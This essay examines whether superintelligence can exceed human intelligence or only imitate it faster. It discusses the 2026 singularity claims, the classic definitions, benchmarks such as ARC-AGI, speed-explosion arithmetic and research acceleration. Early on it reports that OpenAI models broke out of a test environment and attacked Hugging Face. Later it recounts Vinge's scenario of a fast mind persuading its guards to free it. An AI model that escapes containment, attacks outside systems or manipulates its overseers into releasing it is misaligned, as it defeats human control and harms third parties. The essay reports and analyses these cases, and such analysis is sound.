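# Can superintelligence surpass human intelligence, or only imitate it faster?

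## The question and the two answers to it

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves faster than people can predict or control. Both ideas assume that machines can surpass humans, and there are two common answers to whether they can. One, the imitation view, is that AI only reproduces human cognition and runs it faster. The other, the network view, is that intelligence arises in networked systems, biological or not, so it isn't limited to the human level.

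The question is decades old, but it became a public dispute in the summer of 2026, when the heads of two AI companies announced that the singularity had begun.

### The claims of 2026 and the replies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in late July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Shortly before, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, replied "We are in the Singularity" when someone posted about the latest progress in AI and mentioned the break-out (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Musk had said much the same in January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used a weaker phrase in a speech in May, when he placed humanity at the "foothills of the singularity" (The Week, *Have we reached the AI singularity?*).

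Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes an August letter in which Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. As evidence, they cited a 50% rise in new sign-ups to Stripe in a year and said that the number of companies incorporating through its service for founders had more than doubled. Those figures may well show that AI is speeding up business. They have little bearing on whether any machine thinks better than a person, because a tool that thinks worse than its user can still save the user a lot of time.

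In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", and he considered several definitions himself. He argued that technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off and a person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. He also argued that humans have plainly not merged with computers, and that AI cannot yet do everything the best human experts can do, let alone more. Marcus had earlier drawn up ten tasks for a bet on that last point, and by his count current AI could manage at most two. He rules out superintelligence only for this decade, and he thought Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer word.

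Other critics focused on the break-out. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed careless security. He granted that AI is starting to help improve AI, but added that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anil Seth warned against trusting the feeling of being at a turning point, because an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, found two South African experts who agreed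 on the test for a singularity but disagreed on whether AI had met it.

The debate resumed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while fully autonomous driving still does not exist despite billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange.

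It is unclear from press reports how firm the proof is. Giella (2026) wrote in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* on November 23 that nobody had checked it. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) called it "machine-verified". But LeCun's reply does not depend on the proof being wrong. A machine could outperform every living mathematician and still fall short in most other domains. Musk would then be right about the achievement but would have used the wrong word for it.

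### What Good, Vinge and Bostrom meant

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the earliest of the three relevant definitions. In a 1965 paper he described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this definition, a machine must far outperform the best person in every intellectual field. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

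*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, made "singularity" the usual name for what follows. Vinge defined it as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he thought that creating greater-than-human intelligence would bring it about, probably between 2005 and 2030. He quotes Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of an earlier conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity.

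The word "singularity" has had two meanings from the start, acceleration and Good's machine, and I suspect that much of the 2026 quarrel comes from people using different ones. The Collisons meant acceleration, and so, more or less, did Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year, and by Kahn's account he takes it to be the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that humans struggle to match. Marcus meant Good's machine. On this reading Clark and Marcus do not disagree, because acceleration could be under way while Good's machine remains far off.

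Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he admitted he could not say precisely what. For example, he doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the definition of superintelligence that opens this section in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It concerns performance alone. A system could meet it without setting off any explosion, and it makes no difference whether the system is conscious or what its builders made it from. Bostrom distinguished three forms:

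- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far outstrips that of any existing mind or organisation.

The first is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, the second to his strong kind. Someone who holds the imitation view can accept speed superintelligence without any discomfort. Collective superintelligence is harder for them to dismiss than it looks, because if a machine can copy one human-level mind, it can presumably run a million copies and set them to work together. What the imitation view has to deny is quality. (Some critics reject the whole exercise on the ground that there is no single scale on which to rank humans and machines.)

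### How a language model is made

Today's leading AI systems are built on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Much of the case for the imitation view comes from how developers train these models.

A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a big model has hundreds of billions of weights. They start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, the developers feed the network an enormous body of mostly human text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". If the network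 gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39; at 0.9 it would be about 0.11. The program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text very well.

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it matches what people wrote. If a false statement is more common in the text than the true one, pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the false one in that context.

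Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after a shorter round of training on example answers that people have written or approved. The model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Suppose it makes sixteen attempts at a programming problem and four pass the tests. The training program adjusts the weights to make those four attempts more probable and the others less probable. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to use methods that score well, whether or not a person has ever used them.

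A lot depends on where the score comes from. If it comes from human raters, or from a second model that has learned to predict what raters prefer, human judgement still sets the target. It can also come from a verifier, which is a procedure, such as a proof checker or a program test, that checks an answer without needing a human example of it. Either way, reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model. It can only strengthen an answer that the model produces at least occasionally, and the model's first attempts draw on what it absorbed from human text.

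### Three claims inside the imitation view

The blogger Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, sums up the standard criticism of generative AI as the charge that it "only remixes what humans already know". He thinks that the mathematics of autumn 2026 has made the charge hard to defend. Before deciding whether he is right, it helps to see that the charge bundles together three separate claims:

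- The origin claim: the content of an AI system comes from people.
- The ceiling claim: given the same amount of thinking, an AI system cannot perform better than the best people.
- The reach claim: an AI system will find nothing that people could not have found for themselves, given enough time.

The ceiling claim has to set speed aside, because the imitation view already grants that machines are faster. Stated that way, it implies the reach claim: if a machine gets no more out of a thousand years' worth of thinking than people would, then people, over enough generations, could arrive wherever it arrives. The reverse does not hold, because a machine might regularly find in an afternoon's worth of thinking what would take human mathematicians a century's worth. The ceiling claim would then be false, but the reach claim could still be true.

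The origin claim implies neither of the others, although people often argue as if it did. The futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts the origin claim. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says of the machines that now use language, "It did not come from Mars. We created that." He also predicts that people will be able to consider things that were impossible for them to consider a year earlier. That prediction may be wrong, but it is consistent with the origin claim.

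Alpöge's proof, assuming it is correct, shows why the three claims need separate treatment. He says he guided Claude through the argument, and VentureBeat notes that in such work human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. That is consistent with the origin claim. The proof counts against the ceiling claim only insofar as the decisive steps came from Claude, which mathematicians who have read it would have to judge. It does not affect the reach claim, because nobody has shown that people working unaided would never have found it.

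### Two forms of the network view

The network view also has two forms. The strong form is that intelligence arises in any network, and the moderate form is that it arises only in networks that can learn or be shaped by selection.

Vinge's essay contains an early hint of the strong form. One of its four routes to the singularity is that large computer networks, including their users, "may 'wake up' as a superhumanly intelligent entity". Later in the essay, Vinge describes a worldwide network made up of machines and millions of people, each of them already intelligent. Such a network is much closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a mind emerging from computer hardware alone.

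I think the strong form is false, and the training of language models gives a simple reason. Before pretraining, a model already has all its units and connections, but its output is gibberish. Training changes only the weights, so whatever intelligence the finished model has must come from that change, not from merely being a network. Power grids and road systems have also had many connections for a long time, and no grid has yet solved a problem that its engineers did not set it up to solve. A defender could reply that these networks have a very low degree of intelligence, but a definition of intelligence broad enough to include road systems is not much help in understanding superintelligence.

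The moderate form survives this. Evolution selected brains and experience adjusts them, while training adjusts artificial networks. The moderate form does assume that a mind can run on something other than living tissue. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines generally agreed on that point, though he adds that they were sympathetic to the idea. He names the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as opponents, whose arguments, if sound, would count against machine minds of any size. He also mentions a weaker worry, that single neurons may compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the hardware of the time would have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and machine intelligence would need more powerful hardware but would not be ruled out.

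### Why both views can be true

Evidence for the imitation view does not refute the network view, or vice versa, though people often argue as if it did. The best-supported part of the imitation view, the origin claim, is about what AI is made from, while the network view is about where intelligence comes from. Both can be true of a language model, because it is a network whose abilities arose through learning, mostly from human writing.

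Neither view settles whether machines can surpass people. An imitator might outdo its source, as a chess pupil taught by only one teacher may eventually beat that teacher. A network can also be modestly intelligent without surpassing anyone. A good example of the moderate network view is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and can learn to avoid a smell that it associates with harmful food.

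The real conflict is over the ceiling claim. The network view removes one reason for believing in a ceiling, the idea that only human brains can be intelligent. But even if nothing ties intelligence to the human level, a particular machine may still not exceed it. Someone who believes in the ceiling therefore has to explain what would keep a model at the level of the people it learned from when its training begins with imitation. Someone who denies the ceiling has to say which kind of training, and which kind of score, would take a model above that level.

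## What it would mean to surpass human intelligence

Asking whether machine intelligence can exceed the human level makes sense only if a machine's intelligence can be compared with a person's. This is easy on a single task. In chess, for example, the better player is the one who wins more games. But superintelligence concerns nearly all cognitive tasks, and several writers deny that any scale covers all of them.

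### The objection that there is no ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and AI about to climb past. He asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Nobody knows how, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but it is dim in most other respects. Kelly sees machines the same way, since a calculator already excels at arithmetic but can do nothing else. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

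Later in the essay, however, he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction gives the phrase a clear meaning, because a machine that did everything we do better than we do it would be smarter than humans. Kelly thinks no machine will manage this because every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will always be worse than specialised ones. But a general-purpose machine could be worse than some specialised machine at every task and still be better than people at all of them. A modern phone is a compromise in everything it does, yet it takes better pictures than the consumer digital cameras of 1998 and finds a route faster than someone with a paper map. Kelly has better evidence from history, since two centuries after the industrial revolution no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. This suggests that generality is at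 least very hard to build.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. It argues that no single number can settle how intelligent a system is. Someone could list every type of cognitive task, weight each one and combine the system's results into a score, but there will always be another way of doing this that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. The two philosophers expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than an ordinary person at others.

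A single test therefore proves little in either direction. If intelligence were a ladder, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle would belong far below us. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high IQ test score does not show that a language model is broadly capable.

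The best evidence for a ladder nevertheless comes from IQ tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and he attributed this to a general factor, now called *g*. An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus accepts the pattern but denies that it reveals a single underlying quantity. Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed in 2006 that the same correlations would appear if separate abilities merely helped one another develop. Whichever explanation is right, the correlations come from people, who all have the same type of brain, so they give little reason to expect that a machine that excels at mathematics will be good at anything else.

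The essay also discusses the psychologist Joel Michell's argument that psychologists had never shown intelligence to be a quantity like length, with larger amounts made up of smaller ones. Even if he is right, one intelligence can surpass another as long as the two can be ranked. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, while corundum is one step above topaz and only about twice as hard. The steps don't represent equal differences in hardness, but diamond is still harder than topaz.

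The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that a faster problem-solver is not more than human if it lacks consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence, and that the word "superhuman" obscures most of what people do. Part of her argument concerns performance. People can comfort a grieving friend well or badly, so a comparison between machines and people that omits such tasks is too easy on the machine. The rest concerns what it is like to be a person, which has no bearing on superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Vallor could still fairly deny that a machine that felt nothing was more than human, even if it outperformed people at everything.

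### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most rigorous attempt at a single scale comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that experts had given of human intelligence and distilled them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

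Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. The formula takes account only of how it chooses its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. Chess, for example, is an environment that pays out for winning.
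- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
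- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but nobody would guess that. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards agents for preferring the simpler hypothesis, as the intelligent person does.

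If only three environments existed, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist that collected rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 would score about 0.094. A specialist that collected nothing in the first two and a perfect 1 in the third would score about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that remembers which actions have earned rewards. The highest scorer on their scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given all the environments it might be in. They could not say where humans would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already score higher than people.

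Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because they depend on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those will still be running however long we wait, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to derive a practical test from the formula and conceded that this was not straightforward.

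The choice of reference machine is a worse problem, because even a perfect calculation would depend on it. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. A translator program of fixed length can convert between the two, so K changes by at most that length, which hardly matters for most purposes. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion.

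*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of reference machine can make doing nothing almost the most intelligent policy possible. An environment can be designed to behave normally for as long as the agent does nothing, and to never give another reward once it acts. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program, so it gets nearly all the weight. The same method works for any agent that a computer could run, and a similar one puts AIXI near the bottom.

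These machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine. This is much the same problem as with Model X and Model Y, except that here there are proofs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that produced the weights, although it endorses Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by performance in many environments.

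### Comparing without weights

We can avoid the problem of weighting tasks by using a weaker test, under which system A surpasses system B if A is at least as good at every task that matters and better at some. Economists call this Pareto dominance. It requires us to rank the systems on each task, which is usually easy, but not to decide how much a gain on one task is worth relative to a loss on another.

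Here are invented scores out of 100 for people and a machine:

| Task | People | System A |
|---|---|---|
| Solving research mathematics problems | 40 | 95 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 90 | 60 |
| Planning a week's work for a team | 80 | 70 |

Neither side dominates. If all three tasks count equally, System A leads by an average of 75 to 70. If learning a game counts double, people lead by 75 to about 71. Asking which is smarter overall really is pointless here, as Kelly says. Now compare people with a different machine:

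| Task | People | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Solving research mathematics problems | 40 | 95 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 90 | 90 |
| Planning a week's work for a team | 80 | 85 |

System B surpasses people however the tasks are weighted, as long as every task counts for something. Model X and Model Y would have to give the same result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept comparisons like this one, since they grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

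The test still depends on a list of tasks, and the list has to be limited to tasks "that matter". Leike and Hutter proved that if every computable environment is on the list, no agent dominates any other, because there is always an environment that rewards one agent's habits and punishes its rival's. Even AIXI can lose to an agent that starts out with the right knowledge, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you would not want to be a passenger in a car AIXI was driving. So people have to judge which tasks belong on the list. This requires much less agreement than weighting the tasks would, because people who disagree about whether mathematics matters more than child care can still agree to include both.

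Bostrom's definition already works roughly this way, without ranking minds on a single scale. "Domains of interest" limits which domains count, "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and "greatly exceeds" requires a wide margin.

Whether a machine surpasses human intelligence also depends on which people it is compared with. *ARC-AGI-2* is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that panels of people solve all of the puzzles, while the average individual solves 60%. A machine that scored 80% would surpass the average person but not the panel. Beating the average person would not refute the ceiling claim, because that claim is about the best people.

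### The uneven profile of current systems

Current systems look a lot like System A, although the gaps are closing quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of the same name scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of an advanced mathematics benchmark.

OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open mathematical problem but did badly on the simple games in ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives its score as 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI admitted that it was puzzled by the contrast.

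ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them had completed. The figure therefore does not imply that any one person could solve them all.

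The AI score instead measures how efficiently the AI finishes levels compared with people. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions that a typical successful tester needed by the number that the AI needed, then squares the result. If the tester took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. It gets nothing for a level it fails to finish, and later levels count for more. An AI could score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the typical successful tester, or by playing efficiently in some games and finishing no levels in others.

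When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none", so how a model keeps track of its past work evidently matters a great deal.

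The 62.7% figure is the like-for-like one for comparing models, because every model can use the Standard harness. It is less clearly the right one for comparing Astra with people, who don't have to forget their reasoning after each move. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But if cost is part of the task, people were still well ahead, since the 62.7% run cost about $475 a game and the foundation paid a human tester roughly $13 for an attempt.

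A similar unevenness can show up within a single benchmark. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) described an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. It failed the other 40, but on the levels it cleared, it typically needed only about three-quarters as many actions as the human baseline. The public games are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress. But it saw a similar pattern in frontier models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works.

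ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and real life often has neither. Even if Astra has matched or passed most people on both benchmarks, those cover only two of a great many kinds of task. People need to stay ahead at only one task to prevent strict dominance, and if LeCun is right about driving, they are still ahead there. Bostrom's "virtually all" would allow that one exception but not many more. The ceiling claim is much easier to refute, because one task would be enough, provided that the machine beat the best people at it and its advantage didn't come only from thinking for longer.

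## What thinking faster can and cannot do

If the imitation view is right, a machine can think only as people do, but faster. That speed alone would make it remarkable. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience a year in about 31.5 seconds and a forty-year career in 21 minutes. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge used the same ratio to argue that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with guards who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years of their own time, a minute or two for the guards, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

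The same speed would make the rest of the world seem very slow. If a colleague took one minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost two years to the fast mind, and an overnight experiment would feel like more than a thousand years. So the value of speed depends on how much of a problem thought alone can solve. It also depends on whether the thinker is capable of solving the problem at all.

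### The speeded-up dog

Vinge used a thought experiment to question what speed alone could achieve. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He evidently expected the answer to be no. If no sequence of canine thoughts leads to the idea of a prime number, going through the sequences faster won't help.

The example shows that speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do but doesn't give it new abilities. It does not show that people are limited in the way the dog is. Human brains have hardly changed in the last thousand years, yet mathematicians have gone from Roman numerals to calculus and far beyond, because each generation started from what the previous one had written down. Dogs keep no records, but a fast human-level mind could build on its own notes as mathematicians build on libraries.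 Some people argue that such a mind could in principle think any thought, given enough time.

Vinge added that the outcome might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast. Unlike a dog, a fast human-level mind could work on the design of minds, including its own. This is the most plausible way for speed to lead to what Bostrom calls quality. Until that happens, a fast copy of a human mind does not count against the ceiling claim, because that claim sets speed aside.

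### How hard problems use up speed

Extra speed may help surprisingly little, even when a thinker understands the problem well. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves on each turn. Looking one turn ahead means considering 35 positions, two turns 1,225, and three turns about 43,000. Each further turn multiplies the work by 35, so a thinker 35 times faster could look only one turn further in the same time.

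In a game with about 35 possible moves per turn, a player who thinks 1,000 times faster can see only about two turns further (log 1,000 ÷ log 35 = 1.94). Thinking a million times faster adds just under four turns. Searching every line of play in an 80-turn game would mean considering more than 10^123 positions. Even at a million times the speed, that would take as long as considering more than 10^117 positions at the original speed.

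Good players don't search like this because they see at a glance that most moves are pointless. A player who could safely ignore all but three moves on each turn could use the same thousandfold speed-up to look more than six turns further ahead, about three times as many extra turns as a player who has to consider every move. Speed helps a better thinker more, so when a machine does well, it is hard to tell how much is due to speed and how much to better thinking.

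Plenty of useful work also benefits much more from speed than chess does. The time needed to read papers grows roughly in proportion to their number, so a reader who is 1,000 times faster can read about 1,000 times as many in the same time. The same is true of checking the steps of a written proof, although the search for a proof can branch like a chess game.

### Trading thinking time for training

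Extra thinking can help a lot when the thinker already has some judgement, even though the chess arithmetic makes it look inefficient. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how much it helps in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained programs by self-play, using the same combination of neural network and search as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, and then varied how much computing each program could use while choosing a move.

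More thinking during play could make up for less training, and vice versa. A program trained with a tenth of the computing could play as well if it used about fifteen times more computing during play. If the same rate held over a wider range, using a thousand times more computing during play would be worth roughly 350 times more training.

This complicates the lesson of the dog. Within the range that Jones tested, a less well-trained program with more time matched a better-trained one, so more thinking can replace some of what looks like better thinking. But Hex is an unusually favourable case because the rules are exact, the program can try out any line of play without leaving the computer, and the final position shows who has won. Every program Jones compared had also already learned to play Hex, so the result is not evidence that a mind with no grasp of a subject could make up for that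 with more time.

Developers of language models also get better answers by using more computing. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing than the public gets, and can therefore do much more with the same models. This is a loose estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the public's experience of a model is a poor guide to what its developer can do with it.

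### The speed explosion

Speed matters far more if fast machines can use it to make faster machines. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described this possibility in 1985, and the philosopher David Chalmers examined it in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) under the name "speed explosion".

Suppose that designing a computer twice as fast takes two years of thinking. Machines that think as well as human engineers, and at first no faster, take over the work. After two years they have doubled their own speed. The next doubling also takes two subjective years, but the machines now live through those in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

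2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) years have passed. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times faster and about 34 hours of the four years remain. After twenty, they are about a million times faster and about two minutes remain. In theory, their speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. No real computer could do that, and Chalmers accepted that physics sets limits, but the argument is still alarming if those limits are far off.

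The four-year total assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. That may well be wrong, since engineers tend to find the easy improvements first. If each doubling took 50% more thinking than the last, the calendar times would be 2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, adding up to eight years. If each took twice as much thinking as the last, the gain in speed would only offset the extra work. Every doubling would then take two calendar years, and there would be no explosion, just the steady progress familiar from the computer industry.

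The argument also assumes that only thinking takes time. Suppose a factory needs six months to build each new generation of chips, however fast the designers are. Twenty doublings would then take almost fourteen years. Progress would speed up toward one doubling every six months but never exceed that rate. That would be extraordinary by the standards of any other industry, but not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

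Chalmers pointed out that a speed explosion also differs from the intelligence explosion Good had in mind, in which machines design better thinkers. In a speed explosion, the machines could in principle become very fast engineers without ever having better ideas than their slow predecessors.

### Waiting for the world

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly argued against the idea that thinking is the only thing that takes time. Thinkism is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main example is ageing. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing scientific literature and thinking hard about it, because much of the necessary information isn't there. Someone has to do experiments, and these take time because cells grow at their own pace.

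A formula from computer engineering gives the size of the problem. Gene Amdahl, a designer of mainframe computers, argued in 1967 that the part of a job that engineers cannot speed up soon dominates the total. If *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A research project might take 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for cultures to grow. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster would do the thinking in about two hours. The project would still take slightly more than 10 days, so it would finish only about 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 10 times faster. To make the whole project 1,000 times faster, thinking would have to take up more than 99.9% of the original time.

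Amdahl's law treats the waiting as fixed, but a good thinker can often reduce it, for example by designing one experiment to replace five, running several at once, or replacing some with calculation. Vinge's essay gives a much older example. Natural selection solves problems by trying out real animals in the real world, whereas people can imagine what would happen. Vinge thought this lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster.

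But imagination works only where we already know enough to predict the result. Engineers can simulate a bridge because they understand steel, but biologists cannot simulate an ageing cell with the same confidence, so Kelly's example stands for now. His argument is much weaker for mathematics, which doesn't require waiting for cells to grow. AI research falls in between, because it happens on computers but its experiments can be slow and expensive.

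### What faster coding has done so far

Programming gave the first large test of this. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. Under Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold increase in coding speed would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough, since 180% is the top of the range and many programmers gained less. But the share is believable, because someone also has to decide what to build, test it and fix what users complain about.

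Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. *When AI builds itself* also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

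Anthropic also set a threshold for overall AI progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic will count the threshold as met if capabilities improve, or look set to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic said in August it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. An eightfold increase in code had apparently not doubled the pace of progress.

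### METR's measurement

That conclusion held for about three months. Anthropic invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for risk, to examine its internal data, and METR produced the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing and staff, and interviewing roughly 15 employees.

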